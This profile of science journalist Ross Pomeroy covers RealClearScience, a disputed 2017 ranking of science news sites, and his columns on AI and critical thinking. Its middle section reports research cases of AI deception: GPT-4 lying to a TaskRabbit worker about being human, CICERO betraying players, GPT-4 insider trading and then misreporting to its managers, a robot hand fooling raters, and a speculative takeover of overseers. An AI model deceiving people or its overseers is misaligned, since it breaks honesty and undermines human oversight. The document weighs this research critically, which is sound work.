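# Ross Pomeroy, editor of RealClearScience and science columnist for Big Think

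## Education, RealClearScience and the turn to AI as a subject

Ross Pomeroy (full name Steven Ross Pomeroy) is a science journalist who edits RealClearScience and writes for Big Think, an online magazine of ideas. RealClearScience links each day to science articles from other outlets and publishes its own columns. Most of Pomeroy's columns explain a new study or book to readers with no training in the field. His topics include diet, psychology, crime, energy, animals and the origin of life. He rarely wrote about artificial intelligence before 2024 but has done so fairly regularly since.

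Pomeroy trained as a biologist. *Ross Pomeroy*, a profile on the longevity website Live Forever Club, lists a bachelor's degree in zoology and "biological aspects of conservation" from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and gives 2011 as the year he became an editor at RealClearScience. This secondary profile is the only source for both facts, though the year is plausible because the site opened in October 2010.

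Pomeroy was an editor at RealClearScience in 2011 but did not run it. Its founding editor was Alex Berezow, a microbiologist turned science writer, as Dolaskie (2016) noted in *New Team Member* when Berezow joined the American Council on Science and Health, a US advocacy group, in May 2016. The two had been colleagues for some years by then, and Science 2.0's *Best Science Writers of 2014* praised them together for making complex topics fun. By January 2026, Pomeroy's author page at Big Think, *Ross Pomeroy*, called him "the editor of RealClearScience". It is unclear when he took over, though the order of events suggests that it was most likely when Berezow moved in 2016. Pomeroy has also co-hosted a podcast for RealClearScience, but its name, co-host, format and dates are uncertain.

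The longevity profile lists many other outlets among his credits, including Forbes, Scientific American, Slate, Live Science and The Epoch Times. The list probably overstates how many editors commissioned him, because a syndicated column carries its author's name in every outlet that reprints it. RealClearScience, for example, has had a reprinting agreement with Live Science.

### RealClearScience and its owners

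RealClearScience grew out of RealClearPolitics, a site that gathers political news and opinion from other outlets and averages election polls. John McIntyre, a former options trader, and Tom Bevan, a former advertising executive, started RealClearPolitics in 2000 and later applied the same approach to markets, sport, world affairs, religion and science. Forbes Media bought 51 percent of the business in 2007. In May 2015, RealClearInvestors and Crest Media announced that they had bought Forbes's stake, and the two companies now own the group.

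In *Real Clear Science*, an entry for the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check, Van Zandt (2016) found that most of RealClearScience's news content came from outlets such as the BBC, Ars Technica and Nature. Van Zandt rated it "pro-science" and, in a 2023 update, listed no failed fact checks. A good part of Pomeroy's job, then, is choosing which science reporting to link to.

Observers usually describe the group's politics as conservative or right-leaning. McIntyre denied this in 2008, saying the site was a business with no interest in partisan games. The strongest criticism came in November 2020, when The New York Times alleged that RealClearPolitics had turned toward Donald Trump after laying off many of its news reporters in 2017, while wealthy conservatives gave more to an affiliated nonprofit. Carl Cannon, the executive editor, disputed this, saying he had sought money from both liberal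 and conservative donors and that none of them bought coverage. All of this concerns the political site, and it would be a stretch to apply it to RealClearScience, which links to articles on subjects such as fossils and vaccines.

Readers made that stretch often enough that the science editors answered them. Berezow (2014) replied in *Is RealClearScience Conservative or Liberal?* that the site was neither. Of the three members of the editorial team at the time, two had voted for Barack Obama in 2008 and two for Mitt Romney in 2012, so at least one had voted for both. Berezow wrote that they nonetheless agreed almost entirely on contested scientific questions, because they put data ahead of ideology.

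The positions Berezow listed would make an odd party platform. The site had reported that marijuana may harm the brain, although all three editors wanted it legal. It had argued that making guns harder to get would reduce suicides. It backed fluoridated water, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and a carbon tax, and it held that climate change mattered less than poverty and infectious disease. Pomeroy was probably one of the three editors, but Berezow named none of them, and the wording is Berezow's. The last item also shows the limit of the "data first" rule. Data alone can't settle whether climate change matters more than malaria. That takes a judgment about priorities, which politics can influence even when every figure is right.

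### The 2017 ranking of science news sites

In March 2017, Pomeroy put his name to a much larger set of judgements, a chart of the best and worst science news sites published by RealClearScience and the American Council on Science and Health. The project was a collaboration with his former colleague Berezow, who now worked at the Council.

*Infographic* (Berezow, 2017) explains a chart that places outlets on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from evidence-driven to ideology-driven, and the vertical axis from compelling to dull, fluffy or sensational. Nature and Science came out best. Berezow also praised The Economist, New Scientist and Live Science, disclosing a reprinting agreement with Live Science. Popular Science and Wired lost marks for speculation and clickbait. Natural News, Mercola, The Food Babe and InfoWars ranked at the bottom, and Berezow called them "pure garbage". He also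 called The New York Times "a joke" on science and accused Scientific American of having become a base for left-wing activists.

Those phrases are Berezow's alone, but Pomeroy was one of the chart's three makers. He and Tom Hartsfield, another RealClearScience writer, published a separate account of it on their site. Skepchick's *Bad Chart Thursday*, a hostile review on a sceptics' blog, quoted their description of the method. They said they had drawn on "more than fifteen years of shared experience" in choosing science articles, had tried to set their biases aside, and had moved the outlets around a grid during a week of discussion. RealClearScience was then six years old, so the fifteen years must be several people's experience combined. Pomeroy and Hartsfield added this description only after readers asked for it. A note dated 6 March, the day after the Council's article, conceded that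 the rankings were "inherently subjective".

Skepchick complained that the chart's two axes made it look like a measurement, though nobody had measured anything. The makers could have counted factual errors over a fixed period and checked how often each outlet corrected them, but they did neither. The axes also overlapped, because poor reporting pushed an outlet toward "ideological" on one and toward "not compelling" on the other. "Compelling" had no stable meaning either. The makers defined it partly as being of broad interest, but when Devang Mehta, a critic on Twitter, offered a version of the chart that used audience size, Berezow replied that many people read Cosmopolitan and it was still fluff.

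ScienceBlogs' *ACSH is astroturf, here's why* (2017) criticised both the chart's rankings and RealClearScience's partner, the Council. The chart rated The New York Times as more ideological than Fox News or Forbes, although Forbes had published articles that deny global warming. Forbes had also been RealClear's majority owner until two years earlier, which does not prove favouritism but would have been worth disclosing. The blog's larger objection was that the Council takes money from industry, defends industry's products, and had marked down several outlets that had criticised it. ScienceBlogs had its own grievance, because the chart placed it among the ideological sites of little value.

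Some readers liked the chart. *Where do you find the best science reporting* (2017), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's website Why Evolution Is True, agreed with it about Nature, Science and Scientific American but described Berezow as "a bit hard on the Times".

The fullest reply came from the Council's side. In *Answering Nature's Call, New York Times Gets Hurt Feelings*, Campbell (2017) pointed out that the Pulitzer Prizes have no set criteria either. Juries of experienced people decide what is distinguished, and journalists who had won or judged Pulitzers were now objecting to the same procedure. This is partly right, since most editing relies on expert judgement without a formula, including the daily selection at RealClearScience. But a Pulitzer jury honours particular pieces of work that anyone can read, whereas the chart assigned a fixed spot to whole institutions, in most cases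 without an example that readers could dispute. Skepchick's objection therefore still stands. Campbell was also not on the panel, so the reply represents only the Council's position. Pomeroy and Hartsfield's only known response to critics is the amendment, which concedes the critics' main point.

The Council was pleased with the controversy. *Quack Alert! ACSH's Most Controversial Articles of 2017* (Berezow, 2017) listed the chart first.

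Campbell quoted a line from RealClearScience's text that described much science reporting as a morass of ideological junk, "hyped research" and jargon that almost nobody can follow. This is the most telling line in the affair for Pomeroy's later work, because complaints about hype recur in his columns from then on, well before any of them dealt with AI.

### How the columns work and how they reach Big Think

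Some of Pomeroy's Big Think pieces are RealClearScience columns that the magazine republishes, and others are reporting for the magazine itself. Big Think printed an editor's note on older republished columns, including those on the misery of waiting and on who gave birth to the modern scientific method, attributing the article to "our partner, RealClearScience" and linking to the original. Summaries of the pieces reported for Big Think usually include phrases such as "talks to us" or "Big Think spoke to". When a piece has neither the note nor such a phrase, the byline does not show which kind it is.

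The distinction has some effect on how much checking a piece received. Pomeroy presumably gives final approval to his own articles on the site he edits, while someone else commissions and edits his work at Big Think. Berezow later became an editor there, according to the *Alex Berezow* entry on SourceWatch, a wiki critical of corporate influence, so for a time Pomeroy's editor may have been someone he already knew.

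A Pomeroy column tends to start from a new paper or book. He says in plain words what the researchers did and found, often adds an interview, and then tells the reader how far to trust the work. One example from outside AI is his column on "love languages", the popular theory that each person prefers to give and receive affection in one of five ways. Pomeroy interviewed the man whose book launched the idea, and Big Think billed the column as a conversation about the theory "and its lack of scientific support".

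Many of Pomeroy's columns are entirely about why a claim is doubtful. Pomeroy has written that the benefits of two new Alzheimer's drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, are soberingly small compared with the talk of breakthroughs, and that a $30,000 electric car with 400 miles of range and a ten-minute charge "remains a pipe dream" for the near future. Speed reading is called "bullshit" in a recent headline, though editors often write headlines and the word may not be Pomeroy's. In the column itself, Pomeroy bluntly advises that to learn from a book, you have to read it.

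In one column, Pomeroy applies the same doubt to science journalism. He reported an analysis of more than 14,000 psychology studies over 20 years, which, according to the summary on Big Think, found that media coverage of a study "is negatively linked to its replicability". Studies that drew more press were, on average, less likely to produce the same result when other researchers repeated them. The finding is awkward for columnists who, like Pomeroy, write about new studies. The link is a correlation, and the most likely explanation is that surprising results attract reporters and are also more often wrong.

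Not every piece is sceptical. Pomeroy has also run friendly interviews with people promoting a product or an idea, such as Tim Gregory, a nuclear chemist with a book in favour of nuclear power, and the makers of a new kind of jet engine. The guests supply most of the claims in these interviews, so readers have to take care not to attribute them to Pomeroy, as they do with nearly everything he has published on AI.

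### AI becomes a subject

Pomeroy's early columns on AI dealt with religion and grief. One was about whether people who live and work among robots and AI become less religious. Another was about chatbots of the dead, programs that imitate how a particular dead person wrote or spoke, usually by drawing on messages that person left behind. Both came before the run of AI articles he began in 2024, and like his older work, they focus on how technology affects people's beliefs and habits.

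Modern chatbots, including those that imitate the dead, run on large language models, as do most of the systems in Pomeroy's later AI pieces. A large language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, it processes enormous quantities of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word. When a prediction is poor, the training program adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation a little more likely. After many billions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Its developers then train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies and tasks with a checkable result, until it answers questions, follows instructions and carries out tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is one such model. The first stage rewards likely text, and the later stages reward answers that raters prefer or that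 pass the tests. Deception comes up as a subject because this is not quite the same as rewarding truth.

From 2024 the AI pieces come closer together. Dates are missing from the summaries in the author archive, but the archive runs from newest to oldest, which gives an order. On one page of Big Think's listing the earliest is the 2024 article on AI deception. After it come:

- an interview with Dennis "Thresh" Fong, a champion video-game player of the 1990s, partly about using AI to clean up abusive behaviour in online games;
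- an interview with a co-founder of FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems to do science;
- a piece on "personhood" credentials, a proposed way to prove online that an account belongs to a human being;
- a piece on the electricity grid, which asks whether the grid of the future can run without AI.

An article on AI and critical thinking followed in 2025. The latest in the series, "AI adoption rates look weak — but the data hides a bigger story", was among the seven newest pieces on his author page in January 2026.

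AI makes up a small share of Pomeroy's Big Think output, by a rough count of four stretches of the archive. None of the nine pieces that Big Think listed from around the end of 2022 is about AI, and neither are any of the nineteen on the page that holds the love-languages column. That page seems to begin in January 2024, because its second-oldest item is about diet and insulin, and Live Forever Club lists a Big Think article by Pomeroy on that subject under 30 January 2024. The next stretch, which opens around the deception article, has twenty pieces, of which four are about AI, or five counting the Fong interview. One of the seven newest pieces in January 2026 is about AI.

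Five or six of the 55 pieces in the sample, about a tenth, are about AI. All of them fall in the two later stretches, where they make up about a fifth of the pieces, compared with none of the 28 in the two earlier stretches. The true figure for the early period is a little above zero, since the sample leaves out the columns on religion and on chatbots of the dead, as well as the 2025 article on critical thinking. AI pieces are a far smaller share of everything Pomeroy has published at Big Think. The archive runs to at least 44 pages, or about 400 pieces at nine a page, and nine AI pieces are named here. The count excludes columns that appeared only on RealClearScience, which could raise or lower the share.

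Even in the recent stretches, four in five of Pomeroy's pieces are about subjects other than AI. They include columns on hornets' tolerance for alcohol, Americans' life expectancy, the ethics of animal research and how to read a dog.

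## AI systems that deceive and bots that pass as people

In 2024 Pomeroy wrote an article for Big Think on AI systems that deceive people, his fullest treatment of the risks of AI. The article is based on *AI deception* (2024), a survey paper by Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; the philosopher Simon Goldstein; and three researchers at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The journal Patterns published the paper on 10 May, about nine months after a preprint. Pomeroy interviewed Park and Goldstein, and most of the article's claims are theirs. He mainly contributed the framing, which in a few places makes the cases sound more alarming than the record supports.

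### Deception without intent

*AI Deception*, a 2023 preprint by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". People usually explain a lie by what the liar believes and wants. Nobody knows whether an AI system believes or wants anything, so the definition is based only on behaviour. A system deceives if it regularly leaves people with false beliefs because it is optimising for something besides accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user, so a chance factual error doesn't count.

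One of their examples is a simulated robot hand that researchers at OpenAI trained to grasp a ball by rewarding whatever human reviewers approved of. The reviewers watched from a single camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball. The reviewers approved, so the training reinforced the trick without the system needing to know that anyone was watching.

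The definition also covers chatbots that agree with whatever the user seems to think, and models that repeat popular errors from their training text, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Park and colleagues concede that some readers won't call this deception. Pomeroy leaves out both the definition and these cases, and writes that AI misled people "to achieve its ends", which implies the intent that the definition was meant to avoid.

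### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Pomeroy opens with a 2023 experiment by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4 for risky abilities. The model had to hire someone through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. Pomeroy notes that the model had "a little help from a human experimenter" and that nobody had told it to lie.

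Both statements are fair, but GPT-4 had considerable help. The log in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* shows that GPT-4 only wrote commands, while a researcher did the clicking and typing and reported what was on the screen. The opening prompt supplied a TaskRabbit account, a debit card and a fake name, Mary Brown. When GPT-4 ran into a CAPTCHA, it planned to delegate the task to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

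GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. Just before telling it, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The job still failed, because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 went to submit the worker's answer.

Park and colleagues stress that the prompt contained "no suggestions to lie". The instructions didn't include any, but an agent that deals with a stranger under the name Mary Brown is already posing as a person, and an honest answer would have revealed that it wasn't one. Goldstein told Pomeroy that GPT-4 may simply have predicted likely next words, or may have understood what the worker would think. The written plan makes the lie look less accidental, but the plan is predicted text too, so it can't show which explanation is right.

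### CICERO and the simulated trades

Meta built the AI system CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then move simultaneously, and can break any promise. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) reported that CICERO scored more than twice the average of its human opponents across 40 online games. They wrote that they had kept its messages "largely honest and helpful".

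Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England it would defend England there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. Another time, after a ten-minute outage, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

CICERO's design helps explain how this could happen. A planning module chooses moves for CICERO and its partner, a language model writes a message to fit those moves, and filters remove messages that contradict the plan or reveal too much. CICERO plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, so a promise that matched its plan when sent may be false by the end of the turn. A model that imitates human players supplies the planned moves for later turns, and human players betray each other. The planner doesn't check small talk about a girlfriend against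 any facts.

Bakhtin and colleagues also wrote that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves. Park and colleagues therefore probably overstate its forethought when they write of "premeditated deception", though the pattern of behaviour is enough to meet their definition of deception.

Pomeroy writes that CICERO deceived and betrayed people "to win dominating victories". It did deceive them, but there is little evidence that it won because of this. A month after the Patterns paper, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that CICERO won 20 of 24 new games against people. They also had copies of CICERO play each other with and without the ability to talk. Messages about moves gained a player roughly 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, so lying can't add much. By comparison, playing France instead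 of Russia gained 2.8.

The people in those games broke commitments more often than CICERO did. CICERO broke a commitment to a human player in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke commitments in 1.2% of their messages to CICERO and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Players nevertheless took 14.4% of CICERO's messages for lies, twice the rate for messages from people. The commitment figures are rough, since about half of the broken promises the software flagged were false alarms and it could not detect insincere offers of alliance. Pomeroy partly anticipates the result when he grants that CICERO was only doing what human players might do.

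Pomeroy then describes cases he finds more concerning because they arose "in real-world settings from general-purpose AIs". Neither of his two examples fits that description. In one, a Meta system learned to feign interest in items it didn't need so it could later "concede" them. The setting was a negotiation game, and Park and colleagues class the system as special-purpose.

In the other example, GPT-4, a general-purpose model, acted as an assistant making simulated investments. The researchers put it under heavy pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip, but made clear that insider trading was illegal. GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs, then gave its managers a false account of its strategy. When it lied, it stuck to its story 90% of the time.

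That 90% is a share of the lies, not of all runs. Even if every insider trade had led to a lie, GPT-4 would have stood by its lie in about two-thirds of runs. The preprint's cases do not include this experiment, so the figures come from Big Think's account. The experiment was designed to tempt the model, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an assistant would behave this way in ordinary use.

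### From winning games to running the economy

The article's larger argument goes from these cases to a loss of human control. Its steps differ a good deal in how well evidence supports them:

1. Developers train AI systems to succeed at tasks, and success is not the same thing as truth. This is a plain description of the training.
2. Deceiving people sometimes brings success. Poker and Diplomacy work that way by design, and the robot hand shows that it can happen where nobody intended it.
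3. Training can therefore produce deception. Goldstein told Pomeroy that there is "a good chance" of this whenever deception is a good way to complete the task. Experiments support the claim, though mostly in games.
4. Companies will hand much of the economy to AI systems. They certainly want to build systems that could run it, since OpenAI's stated mission is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. How much control anyone will then give those systems is a forecast.
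5. Systems with the goal of maximising profit would conclude that they must stay in power, and would deceive their overseers to do it. This is conjecture.

Pomeroy warns readers that the takeover scenario is "more speculative territory". He asks them to imagine AI systems that account for half the global economy while their human overseers treat them terribly, replacing each model with the next. He suggests that the economy might be just another game to such a system. He credits the scenario to Park's team, but the takeover section of their preprint is drier. It describes AI systems that control most resources and lobby politicians, fund misleading research and manipulate the legal system until the people nominally in charge are figureheads. The section doesn't mention ill-treatment, which may come from the interview with Goldstein or from Pomeroy.

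The argument is weakest where it compares an economy to a game. A game-playing system learns to bluff because its training rewards winning that game. An AI that ran a company would have learned its habits from some other training, and it would face auditors, courts and competitors.

Park and colleagues try to fill this gap by arguing that survival and power help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to seek them. They add examples of systems that pursued goals nobody had set. AutoGPT, an agent built on ChatGPT, researched advisers who were marketing improper tax schemes, as its user had asked, and then tried, unprompted, to alert the British tax authority. That went beyond its instructions, but it is very different from clinging to power. Goldstein was less cautious and told Pomeroy that it is "not science fiction to think this could happen soon".

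*AI Deception* (2025), a newer survey with the same main title as the earlier paper, makes a stronger claim than Goldstein's about whether training produces deception. It claims that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it.

Even if that is right, it doesn't show how often AI systems deceive. The game Diplomacy rewards betrayal, but CICERO broke its word less often than human players did in games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues.

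### Extinction fears and the case for acting anyway

Pomeroy writes that worries about deception "aren't quite the same" as the theory that artificial general intelligence will probably cause human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. He adds that it is unclear how such a disaster would happen, and quotes Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, who called the extinction argument "dumb". Masad said nobody can explain how a neural network on a computer could suddenly kill everyone. He also suspected that some people who make the argument want regulation that would protect them from competitors.

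The separation holds for near-term harms such as automated phishing or fake polls, but not for the takeover scenario, because most people would consider it an irreversible catastrophe if AI systems permanently took control of society by deceit. Park and colleagues do not make this separation. They name human extinction as one goal that an uncontrolled system might pursue, and cite a public statement that ranks the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published that statement, and four of the paper's five authors listed the Center as an affiliation.

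Masad's objection also doesn't address the takeover scenario, which is gradual and doesn't require sudden killing. Masad runs a company that regulation could affect, so the suspicion about motives applies to him too.

Pomeroy reports that Park, in his answer, conceded there is no consensus on existential risk, even among AI scientists with few or no conflicts of interest. But Park said people should take deception seriously because the stakes are high and nobody can rule the danger out. This argument supports research and testing well enough, since they cost little compared with the possible loss. It supports expensive measures less well, because a great many dangers can't be ruled out, and at some point one has to judge how likely each of them is. The case for acting against fraud doesn't depend on the argument about existential risk.

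Park's team proposed demanding rules for AI developers. They want regulators to treat any AI system capable of deception by default as high risk or unacceptable risk, two categories from the European Union's AI Act, which bans systems in the second. Developers would have to assess risks, document and report deceptive behaviour, have humans oversee their systems, and build backup systems that can catch and correct deception. They could release a system only after reliable tests had shown it to be trustworthy, and then only gradually. Nearly every chatbot would count as capable of deception under a definition broad enough to include flattery and repeated misconceptions.

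Goldstein doubted that the tests were ready for this use. He warned that good benchmarks are hard to make and that companies often run tests internally without publishing the results. AI systems may also behave differently when being tested. He compared the situation to climate change, in which companies profit from creating a risk that everyone shares.

Pomeroy adds, without attributing the idea to anyone, that developers might train deception away by changing the rewards or having human raters judge the AI's behaviour more often. But the robot hand learned to fool human raters, so more frequent rating would help only if the raters could see what the system had done.

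Near the end of the article, Goldstein says it is naive to call it all hype, to expect AI's interests to match ours or to trust in oversight. Pomeroy then concludes in his own voice that we are in uncharted territory and that, if AI learns to deceive on a large scale, "we may not have a say in the direction". His conclusion is conditional, but it is much closer to his interviewees' views than to Masad's.

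### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Park and colleagues also proposed "bot-or-not" laws, which would require chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Pomeroy doesn't mention these, but later in 2024 he wrote about another approach to the same problem, digital proof that a user is human. The full text is on the website Freethink, and Big Think lists the article on his author page.

CICERO shows why such proof might be useful. In Meta's 40 games, none of its 82 opponents sent a message suggesting they thought they were playing an AI. When Wongkamjan and colleagues told players in advance that a bot was present, the players became fairly good at picking it out, but this took a game of about three hours, longer than anyone spends on a product review.

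Pomeroy finds the "dead internet" theory, the claim that bots now produce most online content and traffic, "no longer so implausible". His main figure is that bots generated almost half of internet traffic in 2024. But bots include harmless programs that index web pages, and the figure measures traffic rather than content. Pomeroy admits that the share of fake accounts and reviews is hard to determine. His strongest example is from 2017, before modern chatbots, when the US Federal Communications Commission received millions of fake comments on its internet rules.

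The proposal comes from *Personhood credentials* (2024), a paper by Adler and colleagues from universities and from companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. They argue that AI makes deception both more convincing and cheaper to carry out at scale. A personhood credential would let someone prove to a website that they are a person without revealing who they are. It would work roughly like this:

1. A person goes to an issuer, such as a government office or a regulated company, and shows a passport or has an iris, palm or fingerprint scanned. The issuer checks that this person has no credential from it already.
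2. The person receives a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The public key goes on the issuer's list, and the private key stays on the person's own device.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device shows that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. Every few years, the person renews the credential.

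The security depends on appearing in person for the first step, because AIs can't turn up at the Department of Motor Vehicles, as co-author Tobin South put it. The credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is typing. Someone could sell a credential or let an AI agent use it.

Pomeroy spends much of the article on the drawbacks. An issuer would hold great power if people needed a credential to use the internet, and a repressive government that was the only issuer could deny credentials to its critics. Having several issuers would limit that power, but people could then collect several credentials and sell the spares to bot operators. A shared database of identities would prevent that, but it would sacrifice the privacy that the system is supposed to protect. As a compromise, the authors propose letting each person hold a small number of credentials, with issuers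 telling each other only how many someone has.

Pomeroy points out that governments or companies might not build the credential system as the researchers designed it, and that hackers could attack the issuers. Major services might also shut out people who can't or won't get a credential. Sean McGregor, a co-author of the paper, told Pomeroy that "the technological issues are solved" and that the public only has to demand the solution. McGregor's co-authors were more careful in an interview with MIT News, calling for research into different ways of building the system and into its wider effects.

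One such credential, World ID, already exists. Its maker, Tools for Humanity, gives people some cryptocurrency in exchange for an iris scan by a device called an "orb". Pomeroy reports that it had signed up more than 6 million users, mostly in South America, and that authorities in countries including Kenya, Brazil and Spain had ordered it to stop over privacy concerns. He mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company, but not the obvious conflict of interest, that Altman would profit from a remedy for a problem that OpenAI's products make worse. He leaves it to internet users to decide whether the credentials are worth their drawbacks.

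Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes an AI agent called MJ Rathbun that offered code to matplotlib, a popular charting program. When the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and of blocking progress "because of who I am". A credential check could have kept the agent from submitting code as a person, but it would not have stopped the blog post unless the blog's host had also asked for a credential.

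## Whether AI weakens human thinking

AI could also harm people's judgement without deceiving anyone, if they hand over their thinking to it and lose the habit. Pomeroy discussed this worry in a 2025 article for Big Think, "Is AI eroding our critical thinking?" The article relies mainly on a set of memory experiments published in Science in 2011 and a January 2025 survey by Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School. The survey in particular is much weaker evidence than it looks. Later experiments are better evidence, though their results conflict on whether AI helps or harms.

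Big Think introduces the article with an unattributed quotation about choosing between letting AI handle critical thinking and preserving it, a choice that "rests with each individual." That choice matters only if letting AI handle critical thinking weakens a person's ability to do it.

Suppose someone needs $10,000 and has two loan offers, one at 6% over five years and one at 7% over three. Saving the offers on a phone is cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool. Forgetting the rates because they are saved on the phone is digital amnesia, also called the Google effect. Choosing well takes critical thinking, which Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, defines as the ability to analyse, evaluate and synthesise information to make reasoned decisions. Here it means noticing that the 7% loan costs about $480 less in interest because it ends sooner, but that its monthly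 payments are about $115 higher. A borrower who simply asks a chatbot which loan to take is offloading judgement as well as memory.

### The 2011 memory experiments

In four experiments for the Science paper, Betsy Sparrow and two colleagues found that people remembered less of a piece of information when they expected to be able to look it up later, but were better at remembering where to find it.

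One experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. 46 undergraduates answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to identify the colour of words shown in red or blue. People do this more slowly when a word's meaning distracts them. The students were slower with words such as "Google", especially after hard questions, and the researchers concluded that people think of the internet when they don't know something.

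That result has not held up. In 2018, a project that repeated 21 social science experiments from Nature and Science ran this one with 234 people and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that the team had shown words repeatedly, changed the accompanying memory task, and used computer terms from 2006, such as "modem". Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop*, addressed these objections and still found no effect. After hard questions, the 89 people in the final analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to other words.

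The memory result has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it, but only when a practice round had convinced people that the computer saved reliably. This looks more like a sensible way to save effort than a failure of memory, since there is little point in memorising what a machine will keep. Saving one file before studying another can even help people remember the second one.

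The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that the 2011 study didn't involve the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook might have had the same effect. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled later studies and found that people who already know more are less susceptible to the effect. All of this evidence concerns memory, so any claim about judgement has to come from Gerlich.

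### Gerlich's survey

Gerlich advertised a questionnaire on social media in the UK, analysed 666 valid responses and interviewed 50 of the participants. People rated themselves from 1 to 6 on how often they used AI tools, how much they relied on search engines and phones, and how critically they handled information. Heavier AI users rated their critical thinking lower. The survey counted virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as AI tools, so its results are not specific to chatbots.

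The paper reports the correlation as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. The gap matters because the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, about 24% for the first figure and 46% for the second. Elsewhere the paper gives −0.494 as the correlation between AI use and a single question about evaluating sources, so the −0.49 may describe that question alone.

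Gerlich writes that the scores came from "comprehensive assessments" like the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a 50-item test in which people evaluate arguments and work through realistic problems. The questionnaire contains no such problems. In all eight of its critical thinking items, people report how often they do something, whether they do it, or how confident they are, for example in spotting fake news, so an overconfident person would score well.

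Four of the eight items also ask about doubting or checking what AI tools provide. Someone who distrusts AI will tend to score high on those and to use AI less, which could produce a negative correlation even if AI had no effect on anyone's thinking. (People who never use AI might answer "never" to the same items, which would pull the other way.)

Participants aged 17 to 25 reported the most AI use and the lowest critical thinking. Their scores were roughly 45% below those of people over 46, according to Frankel's New Scientist feature *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (2025). Better-educated people scored higher, and the paper suggests that education protects against the harm, but the evidence for this is a small effect that is barely statistically significant. The sample is also far from typical, since 323 of the 666 participants had doctorates.

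The journal corrected the paper in September 2025 because one table had duplicated another. Gerlich (2025) stated in *Correction* that the conclusions were unaffected. The replacement table covers how often people do things like read books or solve puzzles, but its education figures match, to the decimal, those in the table meant to cover critical thinking scores. Two different measures are unlikely to produce identical figures, so one of the tables is probably mislabeled. The critical thinking table also has no row for AI use, although the paper cites it as evidence that critical thinking falls as AI use rises. The correlation may still be real, but these errors are a good reason not to trust its exact size.

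### From correlation to cause

A survey taken once can't show that AI use lowers anyone's critical thinking, even if it measures both perfectly. The causation could run the other way, because people who dislike weighing sources will welcome a tool that spares them the effort. Age could also explain both higher AI use and weaker critical thinking, since young adults tend to adopt new technology early and have had less practice judging claims. Aaron French, an information systems researcher at Kennesaw State University, told Frankel, "We don't have the evidence yet."

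Gerlich calculated that cognitive offloading accounts for about 60% of the link between AI use and critical thinking. This doesn't settle the direction either, because the calculation is based on the assumption that AI use comes first, offloading second and weaker thinking last. Following the same people for several years would show the order more clearly. Gerlich acknowledges that the data are self-reported and the sample may be biased, and asks for long-term studies and experiments, but still writes that heavy AI use "negatively impacts critical thinking".

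Gerlich thinks the harm comes from using AI the wrong way, and doesn't want people to give it up. In the New Scientist feature, Gerlich suggests that someone writing an essay on the French Revolution's bad effects ask AI for facts about several revolutions, draw their own conclusions, and only then ask it for gaps and counterarguments. For schools, the paper recommends active learning, exercises in critical thinking, and training for teachers, so that AI supplements pupils' mental work instead of replacing it. This advice is sensible, but the survey didn't test it.

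### What experiments have found

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people they recruited online. One group worked through a series of problems with an assistant running GPT-5, while a comparison group worked alone. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. The results on those three problems were:

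| Task | People analysed | Correct, comparison group | Correct, after AI | Skipped, comparison group | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

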